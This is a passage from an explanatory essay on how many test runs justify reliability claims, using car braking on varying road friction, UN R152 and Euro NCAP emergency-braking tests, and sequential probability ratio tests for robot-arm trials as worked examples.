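The upper limit rises to 16.4%, although ρ is still 0.3. No other pattern of daily failure rates with that ρ gives a higher limit, and the most favourable pattern gives about 6.7%. The table compares the methods for five test plans, all with clean records and ρ = 0.3.

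| Test plan | Effective runs | Limit from effective runs | Limit from beta-binomial model | Highest limit for any pattern of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days, 10 runs each | 16 | 16.9% | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| 6 days, 100 runs each | 20 | 14.2% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| 12 days, 5 runs each | 27 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 30 days, 2 runs each | 46 | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 60 days, 1 run each | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

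The effective number is slightly too cautious for most of these plans but too optimistic for six days of 100 runs. For that plan, the beta-binomial limit drops to 5.3%, because in that model every day has some risk of failure, and a hundred clean runs are good evidence that the day's risk was low. If the car cannot fail on a dry day, the extra 90 runs provide no information about other days, and the limit hardly changes.

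The braking car is much closer to this second case. On a day with friction at 0.85, it stops in 11.6 m every time, so even a thousand repetitions would not produce a failure. The last column of the table is therefore safer to use for tests with many runs on few days.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, report better results for the beta-binomial model. They compared ways of computing intervals on simulated language model test results that were clustered, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method built on the beta-binomial model contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. Ordinary intervals and those corrected for clusters both failed in small samples. In the main comparison, though, the simulated data came from the same model that the Bayesian method assumed. The result shows that ignoring clusters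 is dangerous, but not that road friction follows a beta distribution.

A tester may also be unsure whether the runs are correlated at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated the least confidence that an assessor with such doubts can justify. In their model, the outcome of one run changes the chances for the next. Their example is an autonomous car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. Assuming independence was harmless in some cases, but in others a clean record justified less confidence than a record with some failures, and further clean runs eventually lowered confidence. The likely reason is that strongly correlated runs can also produce a long clean record if they begin in good conditions, while a few isolated failures would be evidence against strong correlation.

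### What recent guidance says about sessions

Runs in a session can share conditions other than road friction. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. The laboratory was then reorganised, without anyone intending to change anything that mattered to the robot, and the same controller failed all 8 runs from the same starting positions. If the success probability had not changed, all 13 successes would fall in the first 20 of these 28 runs only about 0.2% of the time.

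*RoboChallenge* (2025), a service that tests controllers on real robots, reports that a measured success rate can swing from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model, depending partly on who set out the objects before each run.

The usual advice is to test competing controllers in one session, in mixed order, without telling the evaluator which is which. *Mulligan* (2026) does this and compares success rates only within a round of tests, because the environment can drift from day to day. This works well for comparisons, since a slippery day worsens both controllers' results and much of its effect cancels in the difference. It does not help with a safety claim about one system, because there is no second system to cancel the day's effect.

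For such a claim, the tester has to count the right units. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulated factory where robots do a series of jobs without a reset, recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit, because each job inherits the state that earlier jobs left behind. It also allows testers to adjust for dependence instead, but warns that the standard method, cluster-robust standard errors, can be unreliable with few runs. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Six test days provide only six clusters, well below both figures.

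*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a cruder correction for robot trials in which several controllers share each starting environment. It keeps one controller's result, chosen at random, from each environment, so the remaining results are independent. In the braking test, the tester would keep one run from each day. The tester would again have six clean runs and a limit of 39%, but would not have to assume a value for ρ.

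The test can estimate how the car brakes on average over the six days tested or over all the days on which people will drive it. We can learn a good deal about the first from sixty runs, but a safety claim is about the second. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, makes the same distinction for AI models. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and it computes wider intervals for the latter.

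### How much friction varies on real roads

The constructed car fails when the friction coefficient is below 0.66, and ordinary roads fall on both sides of that value. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, used 2,080 emergency-braking measurements from a route through Berlin and its surroundings. Drivers braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock system at 32 marked points, in all seasons. The friction coefficient was the car's average deceleration over half a second, divided by g. It ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and from 0.53 to 0.85 on dry cobblestones. Values were considerably lower on moist and wet roads.

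*muSync-GS* (2026), a system that generates driving videos of hazardous conditions, uses friction coefficients of 0.60 for a wet road, 0.34 for a flooded one and 0.24 for fresh snow. The snow value is within the range of 0.20 to 0.25 from controlled tests.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66 to 1.05 | 14.9 to 9.4 m |
| Dry concrete | 0.67 to 0.99 | 14.7 to 9.9 m |
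| Dry cobblestones | 0.53 to 0.85 | 18.6 to 11.6 m |
| Wet road | 0.60 | 16.4 m |
| Flooded road | 0.34 | 28.9 m |
| Fresh snow | 0.20 to 0.25 | 49.2 to 39.3 m |

The dry values are measurements from Müller and Müller, and the distances are calculated from the formula. On ice, with an assumed coefficient of 0.1, the car would need about 98 m to stop. The car in the example stops in time on dry asphalt, though only just at the lower end of the dry values, and fails to stop in time on a typical wet road. If all six test days were dry, a car that fails whenever the road is wet would still produce 60 clean runs.

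Published friction coefficients for the same weather differ widely. *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for rain and 0.28 for snow from an earlier study. Beside them it lists braking distances for a saloon car at 80 km/h, which grow only from 105 m on a dry road to 133 m on snow. The formula gives about 31 m and 90 m. The coefficients and the distances therefore cannot both describe simple full braking, so a tester who borrows a coefficient should check which braking distances it reproduces.

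Skid resistance can also differ between two dry days. *Short-Term, Weather-Related Skid Resistance Variations* links short-term changes to road temperature and the number of days since the last significant rain, based on daily measurements of 21 surfaces in State College, Pennsylvania. According to TRL's *Investigation of the impacts of climatic conditions on skid resistance variation* (2022), engineers have seen skid resistance change within and between years for more than 80 years but have not agreed on how to quantify the seasonal part. A test programme that runs only in summer would miss this seasonal variation.

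### Conditions the test never included

All of the limits so far describe the mix of days from which the tester drew. Suppose that a share ε of the car's operation takes place in conditions outside that mix, such as snow. If the failure rate in the tested conditions is p, the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − ε)p + ε

because the runs contain no evidence against the car failing every time in the untested conditions. About seven snowy days a year make ε equal to 2%. The overall failure rate could then be at least 2% even if p were zero, so no number of runs in the tested conditions can support a 99% claim.

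A 95% claim remains possible, but it takes more runs. The tester has to show that p is at most (0.05 − ε)/(1 − ε), and at 95% confidence the number of independent clean runs grows as follows:

| Share of operation in untested conditions | Largest failure rate allowed in tested conditions | Independent clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 73 |
| 2% | 3.1% | 97 |
| 3% | 2.1% | 144 |
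| 4% | 1.0% | 287 |
| 5% | 0% | no number is enough |

It is often reasonable to believe that a car which brakes well on dry and wet roads will not fail every time in snow, but engineering knowledge or tests in snow have to support that belief. For the constructed car, the formula isn't pessimistic, because the car needs at least 39 m to stop on fresh snow and has only 15 m. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also cautions that software whose workings the tester cannot inspect performs in unknown ways in untested scenarios.

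The tester also cannot estimate ε from the braking runs. It has to come from weather records or data on where and when people drive, which have errors of their own. If the tester uses 95% upper limits for both ε and p, the combined claim could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Using 97.5% limits instead brings that maximum back to 5%.

### Remedies and what each one assumes

Spreading the runs over more days requires the fewest assumptions of any remedy. One run on each of 60 days brings the limit back to 4.9% regardless of the correlation within a day, provided that the days are a random sample of those the claim covers. This is expensive, because each day needs a driver, a closed road and a set-up for a single stop. Making two runs on each of 30 days halves the number of days and raises the limit only to 5.7% if ρ = 0.3, but to 9.5% if runs on the same day are completely correlated.

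Measuring friction lets the tester learn from successful runs. Suppose friction on the six days lay between 0.75 and 0.95. The stopping distances would range from about 10.3 m to 13.1 m, and plotting them against 1/μ would give a line that reaches 15 m at a friction coefficient of 0.66. The tester would then know that the car fails on slippery roads without having seen a failure. The tester would still need to find out how often the roads covered by the claim fall below 0.66, but could do that by measuring friction, without an obstacle or a crash risk.

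This approach assumes that the line holds at friction levels nobody tested, and that the friction a device measures also applies to this car. The second assumption is weak. Müller and Müller compared their braking results with readings from two standard devices. Readings from a pendulum that slides a rubber block over the wetted surface had a correlation of 0.07 with braking on dry roads and 0.34 on wet ones. Readings from a truck that drags an angled wheel had a higher correlation, 0.61, when both tests took place together, but that still leaves well over half of the variation unexplained. The Center for Transportation Research and Education's *Impact of Pavement Friction on Traffic Safety, Phase I* (2025) adds that temperature, wetting and test speed affect how well such devices agree.

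A tester can avoid the devices by computing friction from the car's own deceleration, as Müller and Müller did. But deceleration also determines the stopping distance, so the computed friction and the stopping distance will fit a line almost by definition, and the good fit doesn't show that the tester could have predicted the stop beforehand. It may be better to calibrate a device for one vehicle and its tyres. Vinnova's *Tyre road friction correlation to enable autonomous driving* describes extensive tests on ice and snow in which a friction meter proved useful once calibrated this way, separately for each of three types of winter tyre.

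**Stratifying** means dividing the environment into classes, such as dry and wet, and choosing how many runs to make in each. The tester then reweights the results to the operating mix:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of operation in class) × (failure rate in class)

Suppose the car brakes earlier so that it can also stop on wet roads, and wet days make up 20% of its operation. The tester makes 30 runs on dry days and 30 on wet days, one run a day. If three runs fail, the overall failure rate in the test is 5%. Weighting the wet and dry failure rates by their shares of operation gives an estimate of 2% (0.2 × 10%) if all three failures happened on wet days, or 8% (0.8 × 10%) if they all happened on dry days.

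Stratifying by surface doesn't reduce the number of clean runs needed. If the runs match the operating mix, with 48 dry and 12 wet, 60 clean runs give the same 4.9% upper limit on the failure rate as they would without stratifying. With 30 of each, the limit rises to 7.6%, because dry days make up 80% of the mix and now have fewer runs. Stratifying does ensure that wet days are included in the test. The method assumes that the dry and wet shares are right and that the test days represent their class. The second assumption is hard to meet when "wet" covers everything from a damp surface to a flooded one.

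**Testing at the worst friction** relies on a physical argument instead of a sample of surfaces. If the claim covers roads with friction as low as 0.5, the tester finds or prepares such a surface and checks that the car stops in time. Since braking distance falls as friction rises, a car that passes will also stop in time on better surfaces. The constructed car would fail on its first run, and its developer would learn that braking has to begin at least 19.7 m before the obstacle, which 60 clean stops on dry roads did not reveal.

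The argument covers only the tyres. Low sun on a dry road may blind the camera that triggers the brakes, and a test on a wet track at noon would not reveal that problem. A worst-case test also gives a poor estimate of how often the car fails in ordinary use. In their advice on operational testing, the National Academies treat typical performance and performance in the most demanding scenario as separate objectives, and warn that a test design that is very effective for one objective can be quite ineffective for another.

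Narrowing the claim requires no extra runs. The tester can restrict it to dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of at least 0.7, much as regulators set friction limits for the surfaces on which they test brakes. Conditions outside this restriction then no longer count towards ε, but the car or its driver has to recognise when the road no longer meets it.

Cars can't yet do this reliably from friction alone. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) estimates friction from sensors that cars commonly carry, with good accuracy in simulation. The method needs the tyres to slip noticeably, so the simulated driver had to drive aggressively. How well it works in natural driving is uncertain. If a car can measure grip only by braking hard, the measurement comes too late for it to decline the situation. The claim would therefore have to use conditions that a driver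 or a rain sensor can recognise, such as a dry road. On the dry cobblestones that Müller and Müller measured, the car could still need 18.6 m to stop, and on the slipperiest dry asphalt it would stop 10 cm from the obstacle.

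## Automatic braking on the test track

Vehicle regulators narrow their claims in much the same way. In many countries, cars and vans must pass the tests in UN Regulation 152 before an authority approves their automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. The regulation fixes the number of test runs and requires full performance only on a flat, dry road with good grip, in daylight and above freezing, with sound tyres and brakes and an unambiguous obstacle ahead.

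The Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces the UN text with its amendments up to January 2026. India's standard AIS-185, the Automotive Research Association of India's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2025), follows the UN test.

### Two runs, and sometimes a third

Both texts define a scenario as one test set-up at one speed and one load. The car makes two runs in each scenario and passes it if both succeed. If one fails, the tester may repeat that run once, and the car passes if the repeat succeeds. The car must also fail no more than 10% of all the runs performed.

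AIS-185 has ten car-to-car scenarios for passenger cars. They consist of five combinations of target and speed, each tested with the car nearly empty and again at its maximum mass.

| Target | Speed of the tested car | Highest impact speed that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 20 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Stationary car | 42 km/h nearly empty, 40 km/h at maximum mass | 0 km/h |
| Stationary car | 60 km/h | 35 km/h |
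| Car moving at 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 60 km/h | 0 km/h |

A successful run can therefore end in a crash. A car starting at 60 km/h may hit the stationary target at up to 35 km/h and still meet the requirement. In the Indian pedestrian test, it may hit a child-sized dummy at up to 45 km/h from the same starting speed. The newer UN text lowers that limit to 35 km/h.

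Ten scenarios take at least 20 runs, plus one for each failed run that the tester repeats. Two failures in 22 runs is a rate of 9.1%, which is within the cap. Three in 23 is 13%, so the car fails the test after a third failure, even if each failure happened in a different scenario.

The UN text applies the cap separately to each category of target, at 10% for cars, 10% for pedestrians and 20% for bicycles. AIS-185 has the same 10% cap for cars and for pedestrians, but its bicycle part is empty for now. Another UN supplement was due for a vote in June 2026, but the changes listed in *UN R152* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation archive GlobalAutoRegs, do not change the run rule.

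### Where the repeat came from

The first version of Regulation 152 had no such rule. In September 2019 the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) considered a draft paragraph 6.10 that would have introduced one. OICA, the international carmakers' association, supported it as a statistical approach to judging the system by its unsuccessful tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA deleted the paragraph, adopted the rest of the amendment and agreed to reconsider the paragraph at the next session.

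That November, the expert group on emergency braking received a paper in favour of repeating a limited number of failed runs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Light vehicle AEBS* (2019), the repeats were meant to compensate for external influences on the test. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2019) records that GRVA adopted a revised proposal in February 2020. The rule came into force on 3 January 2021.

Allowing repeats makes practical sense because artificial targets never fully represent real objects and can themselves cause malfunctions. Seiniger (2023) makes this point in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, a paper from Germany's federal highway research institute, and concludes that a regulation should allow limited retests under clear criteria. But allowing repeats also excuses failures that were the car's fault, and the count alone doesn't show whether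 the car or the target caused a failure.

The regulation requires the manufacturer and the testing body to analyse the root cause of every failed run and attach the result to the test report. If they cannot trace the failure to a deviation in the test set-up, the tester may test at any other speed in the required range. This is the most useful part of the rule, because an engineer can learn more from a failure with a known cause than from several further successes. It is also the least definite part, because the extra tests are optional and the regulation does not fix their number.

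### What a pass shows

Suppose every run fails independently with the same probability p. The car passes a scenario without a failure with probability (1 − p)². It can also fail either the first or the second run and then succeed in the repeat, which adds 2p(1 − p)². For all ten scenarios, with at most two failures in total, the probability of passing is

(1 − p)^20 × (1 + 20p + 180p²)

Every passing record contains exactly 20 successes, which give the factor (1 − p)^20. The terms in the second bracket count the ways in which failures can occur:

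- 1 is the record with no failures.
- 20p covers one failure, which can happen in any of ten scenarios, on either the first or the second run.
- 180p² covers two failures. They have to be in different scenarios, which gives 45 pairs, and each failure can be on the first or second run, which gives four arrangements per pair.

The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

| Failure probability per run | Pass if all 20 runs must succeed | Pass with repeats but no cap | Pass under the actual rule |
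|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 36% | 93% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 75% | 58% |
| 20% | 1% | 33% | 14% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 18% | 5% |

A car that fails one run in ten is more likely to pass than not. The probability of passing drops to 5% only when the failure probability p reaches about 25.4%, so a pass supports, at 95% confidence, a success probability of about 75%, averaged over these ten scenarios only. If the car passes with no failures in its 20 runs, the result supports 86%.

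A car that succeeds 99% of the time passes the test almost every time, whereas a robot with the same success rate had only a 55% chance of completing the 59 clean laps. Without the repeats, a car with a 5% failure probability would pass only 36% of the time instead of 88%. If the car made one run in each of the ten scenarios and had to succeed in all of them, a pass would support a success probability of 74%, practically the same claim as under the actual rule. But the car with a 5% failure probability would then pass only 60% of the time. The second runs and the repeats together therefore protect the manufacturer from bad luck but add almost nothing to the safety claim.

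The other two categories, pedestrians and bicycles, have only six scenarios each for passenger cars in the UN text, or 12 runs each before repeats. The cap allows one failure with pedestrians and three with bicycles, since three failures in 15 runs are exactly 20%. At 95% confidence, a pass rules out failure probabilities above about 32% for pedestrians and 41% for bicycles. A car with a 20% chance of failing each bicycle run has a 49% chance of passing the bicycle part.

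The Australian draft requires a car to pass all three parts, which takes at least 44 runs. A car that fails 10% of runs in every category has about a 30% chance of passing all three. Passing them would support a success probability of about 83%, but only if the car is equally reliable with cars, pedestrians and bicycles, which is doubtful.

Failures are unlikely to be spread evenly within a category either. A car might never fail in nine of the car-to-car scenarios but fail half its runs in the tenth. Its average failure rate would be 5%, but it would pass only 50% of the time, because the tester cannot keep repeating the bad scenario. The rule is more likely to reveal a weakness concentrated in one of its own scenarios than a small, even failure rate. It cannot reveal a weakness at, say, 50 km/h unless the tester chooses that speed.

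Runs in one scenario also use the same car, track and target, so their outcomes may be correlated, as they were for repeated braking on one surface.

These limits would be alarming if the track runs were the only evidence, but both texts also require the manufacturer to document that the system can reliably deliver the required performance. The official runs make more sense as a spot check on the manufacturer's own testing. Approval then depends heavily on that testing, for which the regulation sets no number of runs.

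At the manufacturer's request, simulation can replace some of the physical car and pedestrian runs in the UN test. At least 30% of the required tests must still be physical, including at least one of each scenario variant. According to a footnote, 30% is a first step and is expected to fall.

### The American rule allows no repeats

The United States chose a stricter rule. In 2024, the road safety agency NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires cars to avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). NHTSA declined to add repeat trials that would let a later success cancel a failed run. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can test them afterwards.

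The column for 20 runs without a failure shows how demanding this is. If NHTSA made 20 runs, a car with a 1% chance of failing each run would have an 18% chance of failing at least one. To have a 95% chance of passing all 20, it would need a failure probability of about 0.26% per run, or one in 390. Yet 20 clean runs would support a claim of only 86% for the probability of success on each run. A strict rule gives carmakers a strong reason to build in a margin, but the agency's own runs don't measure that margin.

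The 2024 rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main American carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025.

### How much grip the test surface has

All the UN runs take place on what the regulation calls a dry road affording good adhesion. The regulation measures adhesion by the peak braking coefficient, the highest friction coefficient that a standard test tyre reaches on the surface before its wheel locks. The nominal value is 0.9 with one reference tyre and 1.017 with a newer one. The regulation treats these values as equivalent, which shows how much the coefficient depends on the tyre as well as the road.

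GlobalAutoRegs reports that in 2021 the carmakers' association OICA argued that a coefficient of 0.9 was too low for a car to brake at 9 m/s², the deceleration that the impact-speed limits assume. Multiplying 0.9 by g gives only 8.8 m/s². Later amendments defined good adhesion as enough grip for an average deceleration of at least 9 m/s², or for the car's own design maximum if that is lower. GRVA wanted to keep the road surface from limiting the braking system during a test.

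In 2026 the argument was about the word "nominal". The UN text that Australia reproduced defines it in a footnote as the "theoretical target value", while India's footnote has "minimum theoretical target value". Australia proposed making the coefficients explicit minimums. OICA and CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, objected that the change was unnecessary and might be misread as a new requirement. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's expert group on emergency braking nevertheless agreed on 18 June to add a footnote calling the value a minimum, and planned a working document for GRVA's next session.

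The word affects the result because grip determines the speed from which a car can stop. Seiniger gives a simple model. A system starts braking when the time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, falls to a set value. Call this value T, after subtracting half the time that the brakes take to reach full force. At speed v, the car then has a distance vT in which to stop and needs v²/(2μg), so the highest speed from which it avoids a collision is

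v = 2μgT

The avoidance speed is proportional to the friction coefficient. A car that can avoid a collision from at most 38 km/h at a coefficient of 0.9 would manage 42 km/h at 1.0, and so would pass a scenario that it fails on the more slippery track. A minimum coefficient protects the manufacturer from a surface that is too slippery, but protecting the public from a surface with unusually good grip would also require a maximum.

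The test excludes wet roads under either reading of "nominal". The same model gives a rough idea of what happens on them, assuming a car that just avoids a collision from 42 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.9 and begins braking at the same time to collision on every surface. Except for the test surface, the friction values below are from the earlier constructed braking example.

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Highest speed without a collision | Impact speed from 40 km/h |
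|---|---|---|---|
| Test surface | 0.90 | 42 km/h | none |
| Wet road | 0.60 | 28 km/h | 22 km/h |
| Flooded road | 0.34 | 16 km/h | 31 km/h |
| Fresh snow | 0.24 | 11 km/h | 34 km/h |
| Ice | 0.10 | 5 km/h | 38 km/h |

The car on the wet road meets the regulation even though it hits the target at 22 km/h, because the impact-speed limits apply only in the listed conditions. Outside them, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy, but Seiniger notes that it does not have to adapt to low friction, for instance by braking earlier. A manufacturer may ask to test on a wet surface but has little reason to, because the car must then meet the same limits as on a dry one.

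Seiniger suggests using the proportional relationship between avoidance speed and friction to check whether the system changes its braking strategy. If the avoidance speed falls by more than the friction does, the system has probably begun to brake later. A tester could use this to check whether the software behaves consistently on a wet road, but not to estimate how often the car crashes there, which depends on how often drivers meet such roads and how fast they are going.

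GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026) summarises a Finnish study of fatal crashes in which automatic braking started in only 2 of 75 cases, although the systems worked as designed within their known limits. In 14 cases, the system in the car that was not at fault could not detect an oncoming vehicle, and in 8 the driver's actions prevented it from braking. The study cannot measure how well the systems work overall, because a sample of fatal crashes excludes those that automatic braking prevented. But it shows that a car can pass its approval test and still not respond to many of the situations that kill people. The UN expert group plans to deliver a revised regulation by September 2028.

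### Euro NCAP's wider set of conditions

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, tests a wider range of conditions in its 2026 protocol. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (2026) that manufacturers could tune systems to a few fixed test points, and that some highly rated systems did much worse after small, realistic changes.

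In one scenario, the car follows another that suddenly brakes. The old protocol had four cases, with one combination of speeds, one impact location, two following distances and two rates of braking. The new one has eleven speed combinations and seven impact locations, which makes up to 77 cases if every speed combination is paired with every location. Cases with higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the cars belong to an extended range, and the rest belong to a standard range.

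Euro NCAP then adds "robustness layers", which are controlled departures from the normal set-up. One group tests decisions and control through changes such as a slightly different target speed or heading, or a human driver in place of a steering robot. The other tests perception under conditions including darkness, glare, roadside clutter, unusual clothing and bad weather. For frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score comes from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from the robustness layers.

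For the decision and control layers, the manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one layer and the standard-range verification tests in which to apply it. If the car does worse than predicted in one of these tests, it fails the layer for that scenario, and the remaining tests are run without that layer. A car can earn robustness points only in scenarios where it has earned at least half of the standard-range score.

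Choosing tests at random has a statistical advantage over using a fixed list. By the formula used for field logs that miss a rare condition, if the predictions are wrong in 10% of the cells, ten independently chosen tests would find an error about 65% of the time, and 20 tests would find one 88% of the time. The manufacturer cannot lower those chances by preparing for particular cells, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the tester will choose.

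A finite grid needs somewhat fewer tests than an unlimited environment. If each of 77 cells always gives the same result, testing 40 different cells without an error is enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than four of the 77 are wrong. Drivers don't encounter the cells equally often, so turning this claim about the grid into a success probability on the road would require a weight for each cell, as with the dry and wet classes in braking.

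Palao and colleagues describe development trials with four vehicles in which testers added cones beside the road, parked a car nearby, changed a pedestrian's clothing or turned the target vehicle. Some systems that scored highly in the basic scenario intervened much less after such changes, which is why the layers are worth testing. Changes to the target's speed, path or starting position tended to have more effect than changes that affected perception, although with so few vehicles this is only an early indication.

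The protocol still barely covers slippery roads. For bad weather, Palao and colleagues describe a layer in which manufacturers supply their own field data to show that the system remains available in rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture. Euro NCAP doesn't verify this on the track, and it accepts some loss of performance. A camera that keeps working in rain meets the requirement no matter how far the car slides. A car could also lose every robustness point and still keep about 90% of the score for frontal collisions, so the rating encourages robustness but doesn't guarantee it in any particular car.

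### Many conditions once or a few conditions often

With 20 runs available, a tester could try 20 conditions once, ten conditions twice, or two conditions ten times. The best choice depends on how the car fails. Suppose it always fails in 10% of conditions, perhaps because its software misreads a certain angle, and never fails in the others. If the tester picks the conditions at random, the chance of missing the problem is:

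| Plan for 20 runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 20 conditions, one run each | 12% |
| 10 conditions, two runs each | 35% |
| 2 conditions, ten runs each | 81% |

If the car instead fails at random in 10% of runs, whatever the condition, all three plans miss the problem 12% of the time. Most real systems are in between, and for them the spread-out plan is still at least as good. In a condition with failure probability f, the chance of m clean runs is (1 − f)^m, and the average of this over all conditions is at least the average success rate raised to the power m. Repeating a condition therefore makes a hidden weakness harder to find whenever conditions differ.

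This favours Euro NCAP's approach for finding faults. It also supports the freedom that recent UN rules give testers and market surveillance authorities, which can recheck a car after its approval. Seiniger recalls the 2015 emissions scandal, when some vehicles worked as they should in the approval test but not on the road. A manufacturer who doesn't know which speeds and surroundings an authority will choose has to design for all of them.

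Repeats become useful once a run has failed. A single failure in a new condition may be a one-off, a badly placed dummy or a fault that occurs every time. Two more runs in that condition help distinguish these possibilities. A car that always fails there will fail both, while a car with a 5% failure probability will fail both only once in 400 cases. Under Euro NCAP's procedure, a car loses a layer after a single bad verification run, and the manufacturer gets no second attempt. Under Regulation 152, the tester repeats the run and looks for the cause, but the tests come from a short list that the manufacturer has known for years.

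A sensible plan would combine the two: run the car once in each of many randomly chosen conditions, then repeat the runs in which it failed or nearly failed. The tester should calculate the success probability from the first round alone, because the repeats concentrate on the car's worst conditions and including them would make it look less reliable than it is. A first-round failure should still count even if the repeat succeeds, since deleting it would inflate the success probability.

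## Robot-arm trials that stop when the evidence is enough

Such a plan still fixes the number of first-round runs in advance. Because trials are slow, people who test robot arms would often rather decide as they go when to stop. Somebody normally has to watch the arm throughout, put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that automates these jobs, in which a classifier scores each trial, a second controller resets the scene and fault detection calls a person when something goes wrong. Most laboratories still rely on people. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), Snyder, Hancock and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting.

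Because results come in one at a time, a tester can stop when the results look good or add a few trials when they don't. Doing either invalidates the error guarantee of a test designed for a fixed number of trials.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

A tester who moves from the warehouse robot's 59-lap plan to the 93-lap plan after a failure gives a robot at exactly 95% a second chance to pass. Moving on to still longer plans after further failures adds more chances:

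| Laps at this look | Failures allowed | Chance that the boundary robot has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

A tester who never gave up would eventually pass this robot.

Medical statisticians ran into this problem decades ago. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's example, in which testing the data ten times as they accumulated raised the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. In a simulation in *Stopping rules*, a personal web page on statistics, testing after every new sample raised it to 32%. Snyder and colleagues also found that false positives increased when they repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, to computer-generated series of successes and failures as the results accumulated.

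One solution is to use a stricter threshold at every look. In McPherson's example, a threshold of 1.07% per look brought the overall error rate back to 5%. But at that threshold, a zero-failure test of a 95% claim would need many more clean runs, 89 instead of 59.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a method that usually needs fewer trials. The tester chooses two failure rates, one unacceptable and one clearly acceptable, and after every trial calculates how much better the acceptable rate explains the results so far than the unacceptable one.

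Suppose an arm that fails 10% of trials is unacceptable, one that fails 1% is good, and the tester wants an error rate of 5% in both directions. The running score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observed results at a 1% failure rate, divided by their probability at 10%. It starts at zero, and each trial changes it by a fixed amount:

success: ln(0.99/0.90) = +0.095

failure: ln(0.01/0.10) = −2.30

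The arm passes when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and fails when it drops to −2.94. The tester runs another trial while the score is between those boundaries. Each success adds 0.095 to the score, and 2.94 divided by 0.095 is 30.9, so an arm that never fails passes after 31 trials. Each failure cancels about 24 successes.

| Failures so far | The arm passes at trial | The arm fails the test if the latest failure came by trial |
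|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | – |
| 1 | 57 | one failure is never enough |
| 2 | 82 | 19 |
| 3 | 107 | 44 |

The tester can check the results after every trial because of how the boundary is set. The good arm is at least 19 times as likely as the bad one to produce any given record that ends in a pass. Summed over all such records, the bad arm's chance of passing is at most one nineteenth of the good arm's, and so at most about 5.3%. For these numbers, it is 5.0%.

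Arms that fail more than 10% of trials pass even less often, so a pass supports a success probability of at least 90%, at 95% confidence. It doesn't support 99%, even though the test uses a 1% failure rate to represent a good arm. A zero-failure test of the same 90% claim takes 29 trials. This test needs two more when the arm never fails, but it can continue after a failure.

A fixed plan of 61 trials that allows up to two failures supports the same claim, and both tests pass an arm that fails 1% of the time in about 98% of cases. The sequential test needs about 40 trials on average for that arm, and about 23 for an arm that fails 10% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average at either failure rate.

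The test takes longest for arms whose failure rates fall between the two rates. At a failure rate of about 4%, the expected gains and losses cancel, and the test takes roughly 50 trials on average. It has no maximum length, so a laboratory should set one beforehand and treat the claim as not shown if the test is still undecided at that point.

Stricter claims require more trials here too. To test a 5% failure rate against 1%, for a 95% claim, the tester needs 72 trials without a failure. Each failure takes about 39 additional successes to offset.

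### Comparing two controllers

Robot researchers more often want to know whether a new controller beats an old one. This is harder to test than Wald's example because neither success rate is known. Two equally good controllers might both succeed 20% of the time, or both 90%, and a valid test has to limit false positives whatever success rate they share.

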